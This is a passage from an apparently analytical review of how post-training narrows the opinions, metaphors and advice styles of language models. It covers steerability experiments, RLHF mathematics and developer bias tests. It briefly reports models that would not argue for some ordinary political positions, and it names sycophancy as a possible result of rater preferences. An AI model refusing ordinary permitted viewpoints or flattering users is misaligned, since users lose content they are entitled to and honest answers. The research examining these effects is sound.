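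The program compares the spelling of answers, not their meaning. It splits each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters and divides the number of pairs two answers share by the number that occur in either. Answers that score at least 0.4 go into the same group. "Cars should be banned" and "Cars should not be banned" score about 0.83, so they count as the same answer. "Motor vehicles ought to be prohibited" scores only 0.13 against the first sentence, so it counts as a different answer. The measure can therefore miss disagreements and count rewordings as different viewpoints.

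Liu also grouped answers by their sentence vectors, which handle paraphrases better. Across all 790 questions, the share whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 40% to 79% for the post-trained model, so repeated wording doesn't fully explain the similarity. But a sentence and its negation can also have similar vectors, so this method may group opposing answers together. Many of the questions also have a correct answer, and a model that gives it ten times hasn't lost a legitimate viewpoint.

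The exact figures are also uncertain. Under the rule the paper describes, a stricter similarity threshold should make single groups rarer, but the paper reports that their share rose from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5. In one test on 50 questions, the share fell from 32% to 8% when the limit on answer length was raised from 40 to 200 tokens, but elsewhere the paper gives 33.5% for 200-token answers to 200 questions.

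Other post-trained models collapsed much less. The share was 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for a Tulu 3 model. In Zephyr, a model built on Mistral, the share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO, or zero, three and eight of 200 questions. Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse, but these counts are too small to outweigh the large loss during supervised fine-tuning in the Think models.

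### Whether the narrowing begins in pretraining

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that base models already favour certain answers and that post-training reveals or strengthens those preferences. They first compared the post-trained stages of two OLMo 3 and two Tulu 3 models, using 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for three instrumental songs that suit a rainy night. The average similarity between answers was already 0.71 to 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and it was 0.81 to 0.84 by the end of post-training. Preference training therefore added to convergence that had already begun. In the Tulu models, the distance between answers fell by about a third during preference training (DPO).

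The researchers left the base models out of that comparison because getting coherent answers from them would require different prompts. They tested the base models separately on metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Assistants prompted for a metaphor about time very often describe it as a river.

1. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. The model learned the form "X is a Y" but saw no metaphor for any of the five topics. It had favourites anyway. In one version of the experiment, 57% of its metaphors for time used a river, and 79% of those for nostalgia used a photograph.
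2. They added one metaphor per topic to the training data. If it used the model's existing favourite, that comparison then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. If it used the model's sixth choice, the figure was 1% to 12%. A single example of an odd comparison, such as "Time is a sandwich", had no effect.
3. They gave three base models an unfinished sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and got varied endings. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama used a river 87% of the time. OLMo and Qwen chose a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers.

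The third experiment is the most relevant to personas because it changes the apparent speaker without further training the model. In the mixture formula, a cheerful offer of help gives more weight to characters who talk like assistants. The answers then become narrower, as the theory predicts if assistants are more conventional than the average writer.

However, prompts that began with three well-known metaphors instead of an offer of help also led mostly to comparisons of time to a river or a thief. With three less conventional metaphors, rivers fell to 27% of Llama's answers, and 26 other comparisons appeared. The model may be matching how conventional the text is, and an offer of help may be just one sign of conventional text. Time was also the most extreme of the five topics. For the other four, the most common comparison made up only 16% to 56% of answers after the offer of help.

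The experiments also don't rule out that fine-tuning can introduce a new favourite. The sandwich did not become a favourite after one example, but it did after five to seven copies, and a commercial training set can repeat a pattern far more often than that. Fine-tuning also changed some favourites. After the offer of help, the Llama base model's favourites were a time machine for nostalgia and a bridge for language, while the fine-tuned version's were a photograph and a map.

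This conflicts with the OLMo results less than it first appears, because the same base model can give varied answers when the prompt doesn't suggest a speaker and narrow ones when it suggests an assistant. Post-training would then make narrow answers the default. The two studies disagree mainly about the remedy. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to take fine-tuning answers from more sources, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem. The Think and Instruct models ended with almost the same spread despite their different data, which gives some support to that doubt. But a narrow range of metaphors doesn't imply a narrow range of opinions, since a model that always compares time to a river could still give all three positions on car-free streets.

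### Diversity and quality

A model can easily produce varied answers if they don't have to be good. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts from WildChat. They grouped the answers by meaning, counted the groups, and scored the answers' quality with a reward model.

| Model | Different meanings in ten answers | Quality score |
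|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model gave about three times as many different answers as its post-trained version, but they were much worse. Some of the quality gap may be due to style, since a reward model trained to score good assistant replies highly will give lower scores to text that doesn't sound like an assistant.

Wrong answers can also increase measured diversity. On six OLMo tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated the loss of diversity using only the correct answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the variety that post-training removed had consisted of wrong programs. The share that remained was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for following precise instructions. Nobody can filter the PRISM results this way, because contested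 questions have no agreed correct answers.

Some of the lost variety was useful. Taking the most common of the base model's 16 answers to each arithmetic problem raised its accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its errors differed. The Think model stayed at about 93%, since its 16 answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer made every model slightly less accurate, because their answers tended to repeat the same misconception.

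The trade-off isn't completely rigid. Wang and colleagues let a base model and its post-trained version write each answer together, with a rule to decide which of them supplies the next word. In one version, the base model writes when

max *P*(next token, according to the base model) < *γ*

so it takes over where it considers many continuations possible, and the post-trained model writes the rest. Raising *γ* gives the base model more of the text and makes the answers more varied. Combining a rule like this with one that leaves punctuation or words such as "and" and "if" to the post-trained model worked best. The best combination scored 21.3% higher on diversity and quality together than the strongest rival method that also needed no retraining.

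Good answers can therefore be more varied than the ones an assistant normally gives. But the extra variety comes from the base model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that the post-trained model could still produce those answers without it.

### Separating the persona from everything else

Post-training gives a model a persona, but it also teaches it to follow instructions, stay on the subject and use a particular layout, so comparing a base model with its post-trained version measures the combined effect of all these changes. The comparison is also weak evidence about steerability. If a base model is told to argue for keeping cars and fails, it may not have recognised the text as an instruction, so the failure doesn't show that it can't represent the view.

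The chat format is one confounding factor. Developers wrap each conversation in a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, and base models don't normally need one. Fortier and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that structured templates reduce diversity by themselves. If researchers use the template only with the post-trained model, they may mistake the template's effect for an effect of the training.

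Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format, the written reasoning, by making the Think models skip it. On PRISM, the distance between answers rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. For summaries of one set of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, even though the paper reports that skipping the reasoning didn't restore diversity on any task. Some of the recovered variety was probably bad writing, since a judging model preferred these summaries to the reference summary only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

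None of these four studies changes the persona while keeping the format, data and reward the same. The Think and Instruct models differ in their data, their starting point and whether they write out their reasoning. The RL-Zero models were trained with rewards without the earlier stages, but they learned to solve problems more than to be an assistant. The "Sure! Happy to help." test comes closest, because it leaves the network unchanged and adds only a short phrase to convey the persona. But the phrase is also a cue about the kind of text that follows, and the test covered only metaphors.

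A better experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same questions in the same template, with no reward stage. One copy would learn from answers by many different people, and the other from the same answers after an editor had rewritten them in an assistant's voice, keeping every opinion. If the second copy gave a narrower range of opinions on new questions, the voice would be the cause, because both copies would have been trained on the same opinions.

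## Experiments that train a model towards one viewpoint

Researchers who write the training data themselves can change one part of post-training and hold the rest fixed. Early experiments of this kind showed that a model's default opinions are easy to move. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes versions of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned towards the left, the right and the centre. The right-wing version, RightWingGPT, moved to the right on all four political orientation tests. But such tests only measure where a model stands by default, so they can't show whether RightWingGPT could still give a left-wing answer on request. Dierking and colleagues measured both a model's default opinions and its ability to express other viewpoints on request.

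### Twelve one-sided versions of a model

Their main dataset, CDEval, has 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The two actions represent opposite ends of one of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions: deference to authority, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement versus care for others, long-term thinking, and indulgence.

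For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards one end and a second copy towards the other, which makes twelve runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and repeated the experiment with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama. They kept back all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other subjects, for testing. At each checkpoint they measured three things:

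- Default: the action the model prefers when the prompt names no perspective.
- Steerability: whether the model follows a stated principle, such as giving priority to personal choice. The prompt insists that the principle overrides everything else, and a question counts only if the model follows both ends of the dimension.
- Recognition: whether the model can say which action fits the principle, without having to adopt it. Again, it must be right for both ends.

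A model would pass the second and third tests on about 25% of questions by guessing, and on none by always choosing the same action.

GPT-4.1 mini, at least, was already an assistant before the experiment, so the training slanted an existing persona. It can't show what happens when a base model first acquires a persona.

### The default moves first

Under supervised fine-tuning, the models came to choose the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their ability to follow the opposite side then declined. After three passes, Llama chose the trained side by default on 100% of questions, and its steerability had fallen from 88% to 0.9%. The results were almost the same for questions about work and family, which training had not included, so the models had learned a general preference and not just a list of answers.

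The training used only multiple-choice questions. To test whether the effect carried over to ordinary writing, the researchers removed the options and asked for a few sentences instead. A judging model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each answer on a seven-point scale. In the table's default column, 7 means full agreement with the trained side. In the column for following the opposite side, 7 means full compliance with the request to take that side. A score of 4 is balanced in both columns.

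| Training updates (Llama) | Written default | Following the opposite side in writing | Multiple-choice steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.28 | 88% |
| 48 | 5.54 | 5.94 | 27% |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| Final | 6.09 | 5.12 | 0.9% |

(The starting default is 4.00 because each dimension has one run in each direction, so the model's own leanings cancel out.)

After 1,314 updates, Llama almost never picked the opposite action from a list, but when told to write from the opposite side, its answers still leaned toward that side on average. GPT-4.1 mini stayed steerable for longer, and its written answers remained highly steerable until the last two checkpoints. A multiple-choice test therefore overstates how much of the opposite viewpoint a user would lose. Someone who asked the final Llama models for the other side of an argument would usually get a weaker version of it, not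 a refusal or the trained opinion.

The multiple-choice figures also have a technical weakness. The test compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, but the models had learned to answer with a full sentence, and some gave both letters very little probability. This doesn't explain the main result for Llama, because steerability was still no higher than 0.9% in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability.

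### Default collapse without steerability loss

The DPO runs show that a model can have a one-sided default and remain steerable. In both DPO and RLHF, a higher inverse temperature *β* means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default became almost completely one-sided at every value of *β*, but its steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest value, 0.5. Steerability fell below 25% at the highest value, 20.

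Weak DPO thus had roughly the effect we would expect if post-training only changes how likely the model is to speak as each character. After stronger training, the model no longer reliably expressed the other view when explicitly asked to.

The RLHF runs are harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice tests, steerability fell faster at higher values of *β*, as with DPO. In writing, the models trained at low values were less steerable than those trained at high values (4.31 at *β* = 10, against 5.38 at *β* = 1,000). At *β* = 10 the default hadn't reliably moved to the trained side, so a pull towards one viewpoint can't be the whole reason for that loss. Training on short, fixed answers may itself make a model worse at following instructions in prose.

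An experiment can separate these explanations only if it includes control models that receive the same kind of training with the opinions evenly balanced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) included this control in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained base models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the share of answers from each party. Then they told the models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer.

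Llama models given balanced training in both stages switched sides on 58% of the questions where they had previously agreed with the party they slightly favoured. Models trained towards the Republicans in both stages switched sides on 2%, and those trained towards the Democrats on 14%. All the models had learned the same answer format, so training on one-sided opinions probably caused most of the difference.

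Liu and colleagues also trained some one-sided models back to a balanced default. These models switched their answers on only 5% to 7% of questions, so a model can look neutral in an ordinary opinion survey and still be very hard to steer.

### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to tell "can't" failures, in which the model no longer recognises the requested view, from "won't" failures, in which it recognises the view but doesn't comply. In Llama, recognition fell from 76% to 11% during supervised fine-tuning, about as fast as steerability. Steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed. On a smaller group of questions, the model passed the recognition test but failed the steering test, which is the pattern expected of "won't" failures.

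The researchers then trained the final Llama models further, using only recognition questions, with the correct answer coming from each side equally often.

| Llama | Default on trained side | Recognition | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one-sided training | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% |

Steerability came back after a small number of updates, although the new training included no instructions to adopt a view. Written answers also recovered, to 6.63 on the seven-point scale, slightly above the starting model's 6.28. The default view mostly stayed on the trained side, but one model trained towards short-term thinking kept that default on only 35% of questions. The recovery in writing is a little uncertain because the judge rejected 13% of the answers as malformed, and 79% in the worst run.

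Dierking and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may also affect the other.

There is also reason to doubt that the models had lost the ability to recognise the views. The trained models scored 11% on recognition, while guessing would give about 25%, so they must often have chosen the trained action even when asked only which action matched the opposite principle. A strong habit of picking that action would make a model fail both tests even if it could still tell the views apart internally. The models' written answers still leaned towards the opposite side on request, which suggests that much of this knowledge survived. The quick recovery also suggests this, since breaking a habit takes less training than teaching six pairs of values from nothing.

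A smaller experiment on real political opinions doesn't fit the "can't" explanation well. The researchers took 719 Pew survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans, and trained Llama towards one group or the other.

| Political questions | Default on trained side | Recognition | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% on average | 13% | 46% |
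| After one-sided training | 93% | 33% | 31% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 64% | 66% |

Here, one-sided training improved recognition but reduced steerability. Even before training, the model followed both groups on far more questions than it passed on the recognition test, so passing that test can't be necessary for steerability. The loss of steerability was also much smaller than on CDEval, partly because the model started from a lower level. It chose the liberal answer on 82% of questions before training; the 50% in the table is the average of the two directions. Recognition training still left the model more steerable than it was at the start, so it is a promising repair even if the explanation for it is wrong.

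### How a small reward gap becomes a large preference

Default collapse under RLHF follows from what the method optimises. Let *π*₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, *π*(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward. For a given prompt, training maximises

Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − (1/*β*) Σ *π*(*y*) ln [ *π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*) ]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. When *β* is large, the penalty for moving is small.

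The appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a term *λ* enters to enforce that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative for every answer is zero:

*r*(*y*) − (1/*β*) ( ln [ *π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*) ] + 1 ) + *λ* = 0

Solving for *π*(*y*) gives what mathematicians call the Gibbs form:

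*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) exp(*β* *r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's, so for two answers A and B

*π*(A) / *π*(B) = [ *π*₀(A) / *π*₀(B) ] × exp( *β* [ *r*(A) − *r*(B) ] )

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, A earns 0.1 more reward, and *β* is 30. The odds of A over B become exp(3), about 20 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 95% of the time. The effective number of positions falls from 2 to about 1.2. If *β* is 60, A's share rises to 99.8%.

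A gap of 0.1 can come from a very slight majority. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, with a loss that is lowest when the gap equals ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)], where *s* is the share of raters who prefer A. For a gap of 0.1, *s* is 52.5%. A split of 52.5 to 47.5 among the raters would therefore become 95 to 5 in the model's answers. With *β* = 1, the model would have reproduced the raters' split. (The same arithmetic applies if raters slightly prefer replies that agree with them, which is one proposed cause of sycophancy.)

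Dierking and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. When they reversed a quarter of them, the reward model still scored the majority side higher on most questions, including new ones. At *β* = 1,000, the final models chose that side by default 93% of the time, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. With 45% reversed, the reward model scored the two sides almost equally, and the final models chose the majority side by default only 70% of the time.

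The Gibbs form does not explain two results. It gives the best answer probabilities for each prompt separately, and a prompt that asks for the opposite view has its own rewards. The formula therefore does not imply that rewarding A on a neutral question should stop a model from giving B on request. The loss of steerability must come from how the network generalises from its training prompts to others.

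The formula also applies only to training with a reward. Liu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of opinions exaggerated the majority too, although in theory it should reproduce the mixture. So did every combination of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning they tried. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers came much closer to the proportions in the data.

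### Setting the mix of perspectives in advance

A developer could avoid the collapse by choosing a low *β*, but would lose some of the improvements post-training is meant to produce. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which keeps the reward and adds a target for how often each perspective should appear. For the question about car-free streets, the target might be the residents' 50/30/20 split.

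Let *q* be the target mix of perspectives and *p* the mix in the model's answers. Training maximises the usual objective while keeping the KL divergence between *p* and *q* below a chosen tolerance. Two theorems describe the best solution.

According to the first, the target changes only the total share of each perspective. Within a perspective, answers keep exactly the relative probabilities that RLHF would have given them. If RLHF favours clear and polite arguments for keeping current access, those arguments stay clear and polite and appear more often.

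The second gives the new share of each perspective *s*:

*p*(*s*) ∝ *p*(*s* under RLHF)^(1−*α*) × *q*(*s*)^*α*,  with *α* = *β*/(*β* + *η*)

A stricter tolerance means a smaller *η*, which moves the result closer to the target. In the example with odds of 20 to 1, an even target and *η* = 30 would reduce A's share from 95% to 82%, and *η* = 1 would reduce it to 52%. If *η* stays fixed, a perspective with a positive target share never vanishes, however large *β* becomes, but its share can be tiny if its best answers get much less reward.

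These guarantees assume that every answer expresses one perspective and that training can reach any distribution of answers. The practical version has weaker guarantees, because a judging model rates sampled answers on the seven-point scale and training compares the target with the ratings pooled over all questions on a dimension. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Anyone who asked about car-free streets would then get the same position every time.

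The only test so far consists of two training runs on one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In the first, the reward favoured competitive achievement, and the target was a wide spread of views on authority. The model's probability of choosing achievement by default rose from 43% to 97%, while its divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the reward favoured indulgence, and the target concerned individualism. The divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the share of neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%.

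Both targets gave no weight to neutral answers, including answers that seriously considered both sides. The method therefore teaches a model to take sides more often, which can improve distributional pluralism while reducing Overton pluralism. The researchers didn't establish that the method preserves steerability, and they state that the theorems don't guarantee this.

There is better evidence that some forms of post-training can preserve steerability. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tests whether models can adapt to examples in the prompt, such as one person's earlier answers. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did this poorly. Models trained with the paper's method matched the accuracy of their base models in 10 of 15 comparisons on new tasks, beat it in three and fell short in two. However, adapting to examples is a different skill from following a stated principle, so training might preserve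 one without the other.

### From one-sided values to personas

Persona tuning uses some of the same methods as these experiments, but usually teaches something other than a viewpoint. The 11 personas that Maiya and colleagues trained include a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. A humorous person might plan a trip in detail or not at all, so training a model to joke shouldn't directly push it towards either. A deeply caring persona is closer to what the experiment trained, because one of the six CDEval dimensions contrasts care for others with competitive achievement. One-sided value training can therefore reasonably stand in for training a caring persona, but not a humorous one.

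A model trained to speak in a certain manner could still pick up the opinions that usually go with it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 examples about one subject and asking it about others. Training on right-leaning answers about economics moved the model's views to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and training on left-leaning answers moved them to the left.

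Their two experiments with musical taste come closer to persona tuning. In one, the model learned from 100 answers by a country music fan, and its opinions shifted to the right on many subjects. But the answers also conveyed a conservative, working-class identity, so musical taste alone may not have caused the shift. In the other, the model learned from 150 answers by a classical music snob with no obvious politics. Its opinions shifted less consistently, and on the environment they moved to the left. Manner and taste can therefore affect opinions, but the direction is hard to predict when the character has no clear political identity.

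When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics and music answers in ChatGPT's usual style, keeping the questions and content the same, training on them shifted the model's opinions on other subjects less. GPT-4.1 already writes in that style, so the rewritten examples may have been weaker evidence of a new speaker. The experiment started with a model already trained as an assistant and measured only default opinions, so it doesn't show how learning an assistant's voice affects a base model, or whether the model trained as a country music fan could still argue for the left.

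The strength of the training also matters. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), the preferred and rejected answers in widely used preference datasets express similar values, so preference training on them leaves a model's stances mostly where supervised fine-tuning put them. Only artificial datasets with a wider gap in values could override those stances. In their main experiments, Dierking and colleagues trained for more than 1,300 updates on examples that all favoured the same side of one dispute. Ordinary persona tuning rarely includes so much one-sided training on a single question, so any loss of steerability it causes is probably much smaller than the fall from 88% to 0.9%.

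## What deployed assistants say on contested questions and in personal advice

Researchers trained the models in those experiments to study a scientific question, whereas the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train theirs for customers. These companies don't release the intermediate versions, so outsiders can only question the finished assistants. The answers rarely show which part of training shaped them, but they show the range of views people get in practice.

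### How many sides one reply presents

Someone who asks an assistant about car-free streets usually reads one reply, so the range of viewpoints within that reply matters most to them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) built Overton-Bench to test this range. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes the test as using human judgments to score how much of a set of viewpoints a model covers.

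*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between political neutrality and scores on one such test, Overton-Bench. One possible reason is that a vague reply can avoid taking sides but leaves positions out. The correlation doesn't show that making an assistant more neutral would reduce its coverage, but it does mean a good neutrality score is poor evidence that an assistant covers a wide range of positions.

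Coverage can also mislead because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a system can raise its score by listing more views, including views that nobody supports. A reply that gives A, B and C along with seven invented positions still covers the whole reference set.

A reference set could easily miss religious perspectives. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), models generally left religion out of their answers to everyday ethical questions. To learn whether people would expect it there, the researchers asked 1,125 people to rate the religious relevance of ten questions each. From 343 questions, they kept the 150 on which people and models disagreed most. This selection makes the omission easier to study, but the benchmark's scores will exaggerate the gap on ordinary questions.

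Post-training can also widen the range of perspectives within a reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with rewards for covering several perspectives. In one test, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored an average of 41.3 after this training, compared with 23.2 when a prompt merely asked for several perspectives. The size of the scores depends on the language classifier used to identify perspectives in a reply, but the trained model still scored higher when the researchers tried other classifiers.

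### Similar replies from different assistants

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar replies to real users' open-ended requests were, both when one model answered repeatedly and when different models answered. The researchers concluded that the replies were strikingly similar and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. If they are right, a user who asks a second company's assistant the same question may get much the same answer.

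The evidence for this is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three of the central results. Four analyses of the replies contradicted the best-known one, that models' metaphors about time fall into just two clusters. The original comparison was also too weak a test, because its baseline was replies to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will always resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to the shared prompt, though some remained after they accounted for it.

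Schaeffer and colleagues' third objection is to *Artificial Hivemind*'s conclusion that developers need to change how they train models. They could reliably make replies more varied with a prompt. In Yao's experiment, telling an assistant to consider diverse perspectives hardly made its replies differ, so the choice of prompt probably matters. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

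Even if replies are very similar, users may still see several viewpoints. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) separates variety across replies from variety within a reply by sorting replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". If every reply is a "both", like those of the reference librarian described earlier, the replies hardly vary but every user reads both positions. Sorensen and colleagues suggested that RLHF might unintentionally push models toward such replies if users prefer balanced answers.

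Variety within a reply can make up for similarity across replies only when a reply can hold several answers. Someone who asks for one metaphor gets one, so if it's always the same, users as a group see less variety. On contested questions, similar replies do the most damage when they all leave out the same thing. If every assistant leaves out religious reasons, users won't get them by asking again or asking a different assistant.

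### Developers' tests of political balance

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. Each company reported its own results and used one of its own models as the main grader.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. One prompt, for example, is a neutral question about the role of the border, and another includes the claim that the country is being invaded. The grader checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The remaining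 bias was mostly personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification. Emotionally charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect on bias.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most replies are not about politics. If one reply in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political replies showed signs of bias.

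Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models from several companies on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story, from opposing political sides. A model is even-handed if it responds to both with similar depth and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

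Claude ran with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The results also depended on how the grader judged balance. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a repeat on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as grader differed most from the original results on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed even though one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

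A model can be even-handed by writing equally one-sided essays for opposite sides, without presenting several views in one reply. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, the highest rate of the six models, and Llama 4 did so in 31%. Omitting opposing views isn't necessarily a fault when the user has asked for one side. Refusals were uncommon, at 3% for Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama 4.

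Anthropic, like OpenAI, deliberately limits what its assistant endorses. The character traits it has trained into Claude include keeping its opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control to itself, and answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

Tests that cover only two sides of US politics can't show whether models can still express other positions. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, mapped which positions models would argue for along an economic axis and a liberal–authoritarian one. Most models had a left-liberal default and would also argue for more extreme left-liberal views. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian views, whether economically left or right, or for views that are economically right-wing and socially liberal. A developer might defend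 the authoritarian gap as a safety measure, but the other gap is harder to defend because support for both free markets and personal liberty is an ordinary political position. The range of positions that Meta's Llama models would argue for grew from version 2 to version 4.

### Five approaches to advice

Many of the questions people bring to assistants are personal and call for views on their own conduct. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine advice on 1,280 situations posted to Reddit, on subjects from debt to infidelity. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote one reply per situation. The human reply was the comment Reddit users had rated highest.

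A judging model scored each reply on two scales. One runs from hard to hear (−1) to soothing (+1). The other runs from −2 to +2, and measures whether the reply helps the person to see the situation realistically and decide for themselves. The combinations give five approaches:

- Healer: supports the person and helps them to think.
- Stoic: challenges the person and helps them to think.
- Technician: gives neutral, practical steps.
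- Enabler: comforts without helping the person to face the situation.
- Doomer: is harsh and offers no way forward.

GPT-5.4-nano, used as the judge, classified 91.3% to 99.8% of the assistants' replies as taking the Healer approach, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The effective number of approaches was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the assistants. Kumar and colleagues call this "persona collapse", but "narrowing of advice" is a less confusing name because it could not be mistaken for the loss of differences between simulated people, which is a separate effect.

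The exact size of the narrowing depends on the judge. The table shows the Healer share according to three judging models.

| Replies by | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.2% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% | 78.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 63.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% | 55.4% | 65.4% |

Gemma and Qwen found more variety in the assistants' replies, but they also put far fewer human replies in the Healer class. The gap between assistants and people is at least 41 percentage points with every judge. The labels for individual replies are less certain. One of the researchers labelled 427 replies by hand, and GPT-5.4-nano gave the same score as the researcher 73% of the time on the first scale but only 47% on the second.

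"Healer" also covers more than reassurance. A neutral reply counts as Healer if it connects its advice to the person's circumstances, and the scoring guide counts gentle challenges toward a positive score on the second scale. An assistant could therefore disagree tactfully with many people and still be classed as a Healer nearly every time. Kumar and colleagues later measured disagreement directly, but they report it for versions of OLMo and not for the three commercial assistants.

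The choice of human replies also widens the gap. One group of posts comes from a forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved badly, and it includes only posts where they decided against the writer. The top comment on such a post is very likely to be critical, and 93% of the human replies in this group fell outside the Healer class. The assistants didn't see the verdict. Even so, human replies varied with the subject in a way the assistants' replies did not. Only 26% of human replies about domestic violence fell outside the Healer class, while GPT-5.1's figure never exceeded 1.1% on any subject.

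### When the reassurance appears

Kumar and colleagues looked for the origin of this default in versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different stages of training, using 1,652 situations from Reddit and three other sources.

| Stage | Healer share (GPT-5.4-nano / Gemma / Qwen) | Effective number of approaches (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% / 4.4% / 5.5% | 3.73 / 2.48 / 2.72 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 70.2% / 27.0% / 24.8% | 2.35 / 2.81 / 2.79 |
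| After DPO | 78.2% / 43.0% / 46.4% | 2.10 / 2.99 / 3.01 |
| Final model | 74.0% / 37.2% / 40.3% | 2.33 / 3.01 / 3.05 |

Post-training made Healer replies much more common, according to all three judges' labels. The variety of replies fell by GPT-5.4-nano's labels but rose by Gemma's and Qwen's. Gemma and Qwen classed about two thirds or more of the base model's replies as Enabler, so by their labels the base model already had one narrow habit, which post-training partly replaced with a better one. The base model also received its instructions in a different format, which may account for some of the change.

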